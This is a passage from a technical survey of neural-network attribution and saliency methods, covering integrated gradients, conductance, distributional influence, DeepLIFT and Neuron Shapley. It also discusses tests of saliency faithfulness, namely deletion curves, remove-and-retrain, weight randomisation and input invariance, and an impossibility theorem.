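The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradients approximate the integral.

In the network with the capped sum, both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient for each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 1/2 over the path. Each input therefore gets an attribution of 1/2, and the two attributions add up to the output of 1.

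This is an instance of *completeness*: the attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. To prove it, let $F$ vary with $\alpha$ along the path. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x_i')$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $F(x) - F(x')$ and each term on the right into the integrated gradient of one pixel.

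The case for the method rests more on properties like this one than on experiments. *Axiomatic Attribution* uses axioms because, in every test it considered, a low score could come from a bad attribution, a network behaving strangely or the unnatural images that the test created. The *sensitivity* axiom requires that if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output also differs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom. *Implementation invariance* requires the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function.

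The paper also stated that only methods that add up gradients along a path satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a counterexample. The statement relied on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where more demand never lowers the total cost, whereas a network's output can fall when an input rises. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input.

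The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the input image gets a score of zero, which is a problem if the object in the image is itself black, such as a blackbird.

### Conductance

Integrated gradients score pixels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended them to hidden units by splitting each pixel's attribution among the units it passes through. If $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the units of a hidden layer, the chain rule gives

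$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Putting a single term of this sum into the integral gives the part of pixel $i$'s attribution that flows through unit $y_j$. The *conductance* of the unit is the total over all pixels:

$$\text{Cond}^{y_j}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

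Conductance also satisfies completeness, because summing over all units in the layer restores the full sum inside the integral. This gives the integrated gradients of the pixels, which add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The result holds for every layer that all routes from input to output pass through. If some connections skip the layer, the total leaves out their share.

In the example with $y = 2x$ and $z = \min(y, 1)$, take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Along the path $x = \alpha$ and $y = 2\alpha$. Until $\alpha$ reaches 1/2, the output rises with $y$ at a rate of 1, and $y$ rises with $x$ at a rate of 2, so the integrand is 2. After that, $z$ is flat and the integrand is 0. The conductance of $y$ is

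$$\int_0^{1/2} 2\,d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^1 0\,d\alpha = 1$$

which is the entire output, while the gradient at the end point is 0. (Dhamdhere and colleagues, who devised the example, print "max" instead of "min", but only "min" makes $z$ saturate at 1.)

Conductance can also help identify what a unit does. In a classifier that judges whether reviews are positive or negative, Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for units through which "not good" contributed strongly to the score of "this is not good", and found three. They then ran about 4,000 other sentences through the network and read those for which any of the three had a high conductance. Most contained a negation or another word that weakens a statement, with a few errors. Almost all of the network's 256 feature maps contributed only to positive judgements or only to negative ones.

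### Distributional influence

In the same year, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, independently proposed a measure that needs no baseline. It has three parts for the researcher to choose:

- a *slice*, which cuts the network $f$ at a layer into a lower part $h$ and an upper part $g$, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$;
- a *quantity of interest*, such as the score for "cat", or the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog";
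- a *distribution of interest* $P$, which says which inputs count and how much.

The *distributional influence* of unit $j$ in the layer is the gradient of the quantity with respect to the unit's activation $z_j$, averaged over the distribution:

$$\chi_j = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

If the distribution is a single image, this is the ordinary gradient; if it is all images of a class, it shows which units the network is sensitive to across the class. The result depends on the choice of quantity as well as the distribution. Leino and colleagues looked for the feature map in a middle layer of VGG16, an image classifier, that most raises the score for "sports car" relative to "convertible". In most of the pictures they show, this map highlighted the top of the car, where the two kinds of car differ.

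Averaging over a class works better for hidden units than for pixels. In one experiment, Leino and colleagues switched off units in order of influence. The class score fell almost as fast with one ranking for the whole class as with a separate ranking for each image. With pixels, a shared ranking did much worse. This is expected because an object such as a chainsaw can be anywhere in a picture, but a unit in a late layer can respond to it wherever it is.

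To test whether the influential units are the ones that matter, they built "experts". An expert for a class keeps only some of the 4,096 units in VGG16's first fully connected layer, sets the others to zero, and answers only whether the image belongs to the class. Leino and colleagues kept the units with the strongest positive and negative influence on the class score, and compared these experts with ones that kept the most active units. The table gives recall, the share of images of the class that the classifier recognises as such:

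| Class | Whole network | Expert from influential units | Expert from active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of the classifiers produced a false alarm. The best influence-based experts used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% of the units could match the whole network. Experts built from active units needed at least half of the units to match it, and they recognised nothing with close to 1%.

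Leino and colleagues picked the number of units that gave the best recall, which makes both kinds of expert look better but should not favour either. The gap between them is large enough to show that average activation is a poor guide to what the class score depends on. It doesn't show that influence is the best guide, because they compared it only with activation.

Correlation is another low-compute substitute for influence. Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, made 50 noisy copies of an image and ranked units by how closely their activations followed the network's output across the copies. A unit can rank high without affecting the output. In the toy cat network, unit A's activation follows the output perfectly although its weight is 0.

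### A dispute about the sign

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. In their example, a hidden unit computes $y = -x$ and the output is $y$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. This is the only unit in its layer, so it must be responsible for the fall, and its conductance is −1. But its influence is +1 for any input distribution, because the gradient of the output with respect to $y$ is 1 everywhere.

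Both numbers are correct. Raising the unit's activation would raise the output, so its influence is positive. But between the baseline and the input, the activation fell by 1, which lowered the output. Leino and colleagues give a similar reply, calling conductance a measure of *attribution*, or how much of the output is due to a unit, and their own a measure of *influence*, or how sensitive the output is to the unit. They see no reason for sensitivities to add up to the output, and note that even in game theory, where completeness comes from, one of two established measures of a voter's power doesn't satisfy it.

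The choice between influence and conductance therefore depends on the purpose, as did the earlier choice between the gradient and activation times gradient for unit B on a photograph of a dog. Someone who wants to push the network towards "cat" by turning up a unit needs its influence, and someone who wants to know which units produced a particular score needs their conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues judge influence by how well it predicts the effect of removing units, which is a standard for attribution.

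Leino and colleagues object that integrated gradients and conductance depend on how the network behaves on half-faded images, which were not in its training data and on which its behaviour may be erratic. Averaging over real photographs avoids this.

Completeness also doesn't guarantee that increasing a unit with positive conductance would raise the output at the actual input. For example, a layer might have a single unit whose activation rises steadily along the path, while the output climbs from 0 to 2 and then falls back to 1. The unit's conductance must equal the net change in output, which is 1, but increasing its activation at the actual input lowers the output.

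Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for input features. It covers methods, such as integrated gradients, that satisfy completeness and treat features separately when the model simply adds up their effects. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, using these methods' scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output is not guaranteed to work better than random guessing.

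This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend the plain gradient for very small changes to the input. For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs to find out.

### How well the scores agree with ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested four measures of importance by removing feature maps from Inception, an image classifier with 5,484 feature maps in the layers they studied. The measures were conductance, activation, activation times gradient, and "internal influence", which is distributional influence averaged over the path from the baseline. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten maps with the highest values on each measure, removed each map on its own, and recorded the drop in the score of the predicted class. They did a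 similar test on 100 sentences with the sentiment classifier.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested how well the maps chosen by each measure predict the class. For sets of five ImageNet classes, they selected the maps with the highest scores under each measure and trained a linear classifier on those maps alone.

| Measure | Correlation with ablation, ImageNet | Correlation with ablation, sentiment | Class accuracy from 5 maps | Class accuracy from 20 maps |
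|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

The correlation of 0.07 means that, among the most active maps, activity barely predicted which ones the score depended on more. The negative correlation for internal influence shows that the problem with signs also occurs in trained networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues trace this problem to the numbers that represent words in the sentiment classifier. These numbers are mostly negative, and internal influence leaves them out of the calculation.

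Activation times gradient did better than conductance, but Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this is an artefact of the test. Removing one map while leaving the others in place is much like computing a gradient with a large step, which favours activation times gradient. In the capped sum, for example, removing either input alone changes nothing, and activation times gradient is 0 for both, so it matches the removal test exactly. Conductance gives each input 1/2, which reflects the output's dependence on both inputs but disagrees with the test. The comparison is also mismatched because conductance measures a unit relative to its activation on a black image, while the removals set the activation to zero.

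Still, the agreement is an artefact only if one wants to measure something other than the effect of removing single units. Activation times gradient predicted that effect more accurately and with less computation.

Removing several maps together is a fairer test of conductance. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed maps in order of conductance, the network's prediction changed after an average of 3.7 maps. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and none needed more than 16. Removing the top ten maps by internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. The comparison leaves out activation times gradient, the one measure that had done better in the first test.

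The last two columns of the table, where conductance did best, measure what the maps respond to. A unit like A, which identifies cats perfectly but has no effect, would score very well in those columns. The results suggest that maps with high conductance for a class also tend to carry information about it, but they are not evidence that conductance measures importance correctly.

Lundstrom and colleagues later removed units from ResNet-152, a deeper image classifier, in order of average conductance. In an early convolutional layer, accuracy collapsed quickly when they removed the highest-conductance units first, and held up better than under random removal when they removed the lowest first. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They suspect that importance is spread evenly there because the layer serves 1,000 classes. When they ranked that layer's units by conductance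 for the class "lemon" alone, removing the top units soon destroyed the network's ability to recognise lemons.

### A faster formula, and DeepLIFT

Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their test to 100 images because conductance was slow to compute. In its original form, it requires the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to every pixel. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that these gradients are unnecessary. If one moves the sum over pixels inside the integral, it becomes

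$$\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \frac{dy}{d\alpha}$$

which is just the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the path. Therefore

$$\text{Cond}^{y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \approx \sum_{k=1}^n \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\right|_{k}\,(y_k - y_{k-1})$$

Here $y_k$ is the unit's activation at step $k$ of $n$. The method multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step. This is integrated gradients at the hidden layer, except that the activations follow whatever path the lower layers produce as the image fades. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje call it *Neuron Integrated Gradients*.

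Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the path through the hidden layer can double back. A unit can then have nonzero conductance even though removing it would not change the output on the real input. Suppose $p$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, $q$ rises from 0 to 1 in the first half and returns to 0 in the second, and the output is $p \times q$. The gradient with respect to $q$ is $p$, which averages 0.25 while $q$ rises and 0.75 while it falls. The conductance of $q$ is therefore 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, although $q$ is 0 on the real input. The conductance of $p$ is 0.5, so the total is 0, which is correct because the output is 0 at both ends of the path.

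A common variant averages the gradient over the whole path, then multiplies that average by the unit's total change. This gives $q$ the more sensible score of 0, but $p$ still gets 0.5, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes conductance as arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but notes that recent benchmarks use such variants instead. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) still uses conductance to measure how much each position in a text matters at each layer of a language model.

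Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced *DeepLIFT* in 2017. It avoids the saturation problem without using a path. The method runs the network on the real input and on a reference input, the baseline, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. It then divides the difference in the output among the units, working backwards through the network. At a nonlinear step with input $x$ and output $y$, the basic rule, called the *Rescale rule*, replaces the gradient with the ratio of the two differences, $\Delta y / \Delta x$. In the example with $z = \min(y, 1)$, the unit $y$ differs from its reference by 2 and the output $z$ differs by 1. The ratio $\Delta z / \Delta y$ is therefore 1/2, and the contribution of $y$ is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as its conductance.

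A second rule, *RevealCancel*, treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately, because the basic rule can miss inputs that partly cancel each other out.

Both rules preserve completeness, but DeepLIFT isn't implementation invariant. Two networks that compute the same function can get different scores, because ratios of large differences don't follow the chain rule the way gradients do.

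Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared the methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits. To make the ablation test suit these methods better, they reset units to their activations on the reference image instead of to zero, and they simultaneously reset the 10% of units that differed most from the reference. They measured error as the absolute difference between the actual change in the output and the sum of the units' scores.

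| Method | Average error, first layer | Average error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 458 | 256 | 564 s |
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457 | 255 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454 | 255 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, both rules | 422 | 146 | 15 s |

DeepLIFT with both rules was the most accurate, and took under 3% of the time that Neuron Integrated Gradients needed, though better batching would narrow that gap. Using a hundred steps instead of ten didn't reduce the error of Neuron Integrated Gradients. More surprisingly, a single gradient (second row) did as well as the whole path. Saturation evidently mattered little in this small network, at least for the scores before the softmax. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje warn against expecting the same elsewhere, but the result shows that the problem conductance solves in theory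 need not be the main source of error in practice.

### Units that act jointly

Suppose an output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Along the straight path from the baseline, the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients give it the whole output and the second input nothing. But if the second input were 0, the output would also be 0. *Axiomatic Attribution* compares this attribution with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, which gives each input 1/2. The paper calls the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

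Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply the Shapley value to the units of a network. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance, for example its accuracy, when only the units in the set $S$ work normally and every other unit is stuck at its average activation. Start with all $n$ units stuck, free them one by one in a random order, and note how much performance changes when unit $i$ comes free. The unit's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

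$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

$N$ is the set of all units. The values add up to the difference in performance between the full network and the network with every unit held fixed. A unit that never affects performance gets 0, and two interchangeable units get the same value.

Two of the earlier toy networks illustrate this. In the first, accuracy is 100% when units D and E are both free and 50% otherwise. Whichever unit is freed second adds the whole 50 points, so each has a Shapley value of 25 points. In the second, either unit B or its duplicate is enough. The first one freed adds 50 points and the second adds nothing, so each again has a value of 25 points. Removing one unit at a time would give D and E 50 points each, which is twice the total, and B and its duplicate 0 each. The Shapley values add up to the right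 total in both networks, but they are the same in both, so they can't be used to tell whether a network needs both units or just one of them.

The exact calculation is infeasible for real networks. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of $n$ components requires intervening on every subset, which means $2^n$ runs. Inception-v3, the image classifier that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 feature maps, so they sampled random orders of the maps. They skipped the parts of each order where so few maps were free that the network no longer worked, and stopped sampling a map once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, stopping early in this way cut the samples per map from about 100,000 to under 10,000 for most maps.

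Only a few maps were important. Removing the 10 with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random maps had no effect.

Ranking maps by conductance instead of Shapley value meant removing about twice as many to bring accuracy down to chance. For the class "carousel", removing the top 10 and top 20 maps by Shapley value lowered accuracy to 20% and 8%, while removing the top maps by conductance lowered it to 64% and 40%. In a network that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to find and remove the maps that most reduced accuracy on a balanced set of faces. This raised accuracy on that set from 84.9% to 91.7%, and for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Removing maps by conductance raised overall accuracy to 88.7% after 105 removals, many more than with Shapley values.

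These comparisons favor Neuron Shapley because it scores maps by removing them and measuring performance, which is also how the comparisons judge the scores. Conductance starts from class scores on single images. Single ablation is a fairer comparison, because it uses the same removals and the same measure of performance but tests each map only with all the others in place. In Ghorbani and Zou's tests on four classes, single ablation was also worse than Neuron Shapley at finding the maps that a class depends on, which suggests that joint effects like those in the toy networks also matter in real ones.

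## Tests of whether saliency scores describe the model

When two saliency methods disagree about a real network, there are no correct scores to check them against, and comparisons by removal favour methods such as Neuron Shapley. From 2015 to 2018, researchers proposed four tests that need no correct scores. Each changes the image, the training data, the weights or the encoding of the input, and checks whether the scores react as a good method's scores should. Nearly all the results concern pixels, and they conflict. For example, guided backpropagation does better than the plain gradient in some deletion tests but fails a randomisation test that the gradient passes.

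### Deletion curves

A deletion test destroys the image in the order that the saliency map gives. One replaces the highest-scoring region, runs the network, replaces the next region, and so on. If the map is good, the class score $f$ should fall quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, measure this by the average drop over the first $L$ steps, the "area over the perturbation curve":

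$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. If two replacements take the score from 10 to 6 to 4, the area is (0 + 4 + 6)/3 = 3.3. If the same replacements in the opposite order take it from 10 to 8 to 4, the area is 2.7.

Samek and colleagues compared the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues, DeconvNet, and *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). LRP starts with the class score and passes it backward through the network, dividing each unit's share (its relevance) among its inputs in proportion to how much they contributed to its activation. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

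The test used 5,040 images from each of three collections and replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image, with random colours. LRP had the largest area on all three collections, and DeconvNet came second. Gradient maps came last, and they did worse than a random order on SUN397, a set of scenes outside the classifier's training data. All five researchers also helped develop LRP, though the test doesn't use LRP's rules.

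The gradient does poorly partly because it estimates the effect of a tiny change, and random colours are a large one. A more general objection is that an image full of coloured squares resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the network has lost information it needs. Li and Janson call this problem spoofing when it occurs in hidden units.

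Deletion curves are still widely used, often with *insertion curves*, which start from a blurred image and restore the highest-scoring parts first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve as its main measure, but notes that such measures can be sensitive to their settings.

### Removal with retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that removing pixels can lower a network's accuracy largely because the altered images are unlike those it trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

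Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), therefore trains new networks. One ranks the pixels of every training and test image by saliency, replaces the top fraction with the average colour, and trains a network from scratch on the result. If the map found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than after random removal. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting, on ImageNet, on Birdsnap (bird species) and on Food 101 (dishes). The table gives the accuracy after the removal of 90% of the pixels:

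| Pixels removed by | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random choice | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
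| VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The three standard methods were worse than chance at finding informative pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were far better. Both compute the gradient on 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The standard methods failed partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed scores. Pixels with strongly negative scores were therefore removed last, although they too can carry information. Squaring a single map, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, was enough to make all three methods slightly better than random. The maps of Simonyan and colleagues use absolute values, so they are closer to this squared version.

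Squaring doesn't explain the much larger advantage of the last two methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels all over the image. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a new network can compensate for scattered missing pixels more easily than for a missing bird. This suggests that the test favours smooth maps, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry ones. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10 and found that smoothing its own method's maps, which adds no information about the network, raised their scores to match the best.

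The retrained network is also a different network. If two parts of an image carry the same information and the original network used only one of them, the retrained network can learn to use the other, so removing the part the original used doesn't reduce accuracy. A small fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the saliency map is wrong about the original network, although a sharp fall shows that the map marked information that isn't available elsewhere in the images.

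### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the network while keeping the images the same. In one test, they replaced its weights with random numbers, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the weights do. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

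"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether saliency maps change when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. The tests used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

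For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on how the maps were compared. With signs kept, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps stayed similar when compared by absolute value, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still resembles the original. Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the comparison. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those of guided backpropagation.

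Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain why many methods with modified backward passes ignore the last layers. Some of these methods, including one form of LRP, pass down only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose several layers all have the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

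Suppose the signals for two classes start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying them by one layer's matrix gives (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and after three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting signal toward the same direction. The saliency map then looks the same whichever class it is meant to explain. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

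Sixt and colleagues tested eight modified methods, and only DeepLIFT passed. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When the researchers removed this interaction, the signals converged as predicted, which gradients don't do.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend the methods that failed; several of them had helped to develop LRP. They accept that a map should change with the weights, but not that more change means a better method. One factor in SSIM is

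$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy.

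Randomising a layer may also change the network's output less than one would expect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones, because other connections carry activations around that layer. An accurate saliency map should therefore stay similar too.

In Binder and colleagues' deletion test, which replaced regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients. This result doesn't settle the dispute, because a map that outlines the object in a single-object photograph will do well on deletion even if it ignores which class it should explain. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test, but guided backpropagation has difficulty passing that too, since Sixt and colleagues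 found that its map stayed identical when they randomised the last layer.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between the maps of random and trained networks to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both networks' maps may highlight the digit, which is correct for the trained network. They built tasks that added a distracting object. In one, a picture of an espresso appeared next to a picture of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. For the trained network, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso. For a random network, they highlighted both pictures. This shows that guided backpropagation depends on some of the weights, but not that it depends on the weights of the last layer.

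*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task.

### A shift that the network cancels out

Two networks can do the same thing with differently encoded images. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes $w^T x + b$. If we add a fixed image $m$ to every input and change the unit's constant from $b$ to $b - w^T m$, the shift cancels out:

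$$w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b$$

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compare two networks whose inputs differ by a constant shift. The first layer of one network compensates for the shift, and all later layers are the same in both. They argue that a saliency method should give both networks the same map, and call this *input invariance*. They tested it on a digit classifier with an accuracy of 98.3%, using pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other.

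The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Input times gradient failed. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.3 and a gradient of 2 gives a product of 0.6, but in the other encoding its value is −0.7 and the product is −1.4. LRP also failed, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest pixel value. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image and let the network cancel it out, the checkerboard appeared in the map.

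These failures come from the baseline. A baseline of zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the digit is compared with a different picture in each map. If one shifts the baseline along with the images, the difference $x - x'$ stays the same, and integrated gradients give the same map for any shift, including the checkerboard. One should therefore choose a baseline for what it represents rather than for its numerical value.

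Passing the uniform shift test is weak evidence that a saliency method describes the model. An edge detector would also pass, because adding the same value to every pixel doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels.

### The impossibility theorem

The tests so far compare particular methods, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits integrated gradients and many others at once, including SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Suppose someone wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves up to a distance $\delta$ from its present value. There are two possibilities, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and the person must choose between them from the attribution alone. *Specificity* is the lowest probability of a correct choice among all models where the first possibility is true, and *sensitivity* is the same for the second. Then

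$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, with either a single baseline input or an average over several. It is also linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.
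- The baseline puts some weight outside the range of $\pm\delta$ around the feature's present value. A black image usually does.
- The possible models include those that behave in either way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

An example with a single feature shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the feature's value is 1 and its baseline is 0. Near 1, one model computes $x$ and another computes $2 - x$, so both output 1 at the present value, but the first model's output rises with the feature while the second's falls. If both output 0 at the baseline, completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. If we changed the first model only far from 1, so that it output 5 at the baseline, the feature's score would become −4 even though the model was unchanged near the present value.

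In their experiments on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to the level of guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no better than guessing on images.

The theorem leaves several ways out. For a linear model, these methods describe the effect of each feature exactly. The two alternatives that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, the gradient and running the model on changed inputs, also come with guarantees. For small enough changes, the gradient distinguishes sensitive from insensitive features perfectly. For larger ones, if the model's slope never exceeds $L$, then $n$ random tries detect a change in output of at least $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

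$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With a slope of at most 1, a 5% change in one feature and a 1% change in output, five tries give 92%. With ten features that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 tries.

Correlated features are another problem, because equally accurate models can rely on either of two features that carry the same information, and a single ranking cannot be right for both models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in such cases. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for very simple functions and shows that scoring groups of features instead of single features can avoid this limitation.

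### Hidden units and the tests of 2025 and 2026

Deletion carries over to hidden units most directly, because there it is simply ablation, with unusual activations in place of strange images.

Randomising the weights in layers below a unit changes what the unit responds to, so its scores before and after can't be meaningfully compared. Randomising only the layers above doesn't change its activations. In the cat network, giving A, B and C new random outgoing weights would change the effect of ablating each unit, but their class selectivity indices would still be 1, 1 and 0. Any measure computed from activations alone will fail this test as a measure of importance, though it can still be a good measure of what a unit responds to. Comparisons by outline or SSIM don't work for units that aren't arranged as a picture.

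The shift test does still apply. If we subtract 1 from C's activation on every photograph and add a constant 3 to the cat score, the network gives the same answers as before. Activation times gradient for C drops from 3 to 0, so it fails the test. The gradient times the difference between the activation and its average is 0 both times, so it passes. The plain gradient is instead sensitive to changes of scale. If B's activation doubles and its weight halves, its gradient falls from 2 to 1, while activation times gradient on a cat stays at 2.

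Removal with retraining can also be applied to units. It tests whether a network needs the unit to learn the task, which ablation does not test. If we remove B from the cat network and retrain the network, it can use A and still classify every photograph correctly.

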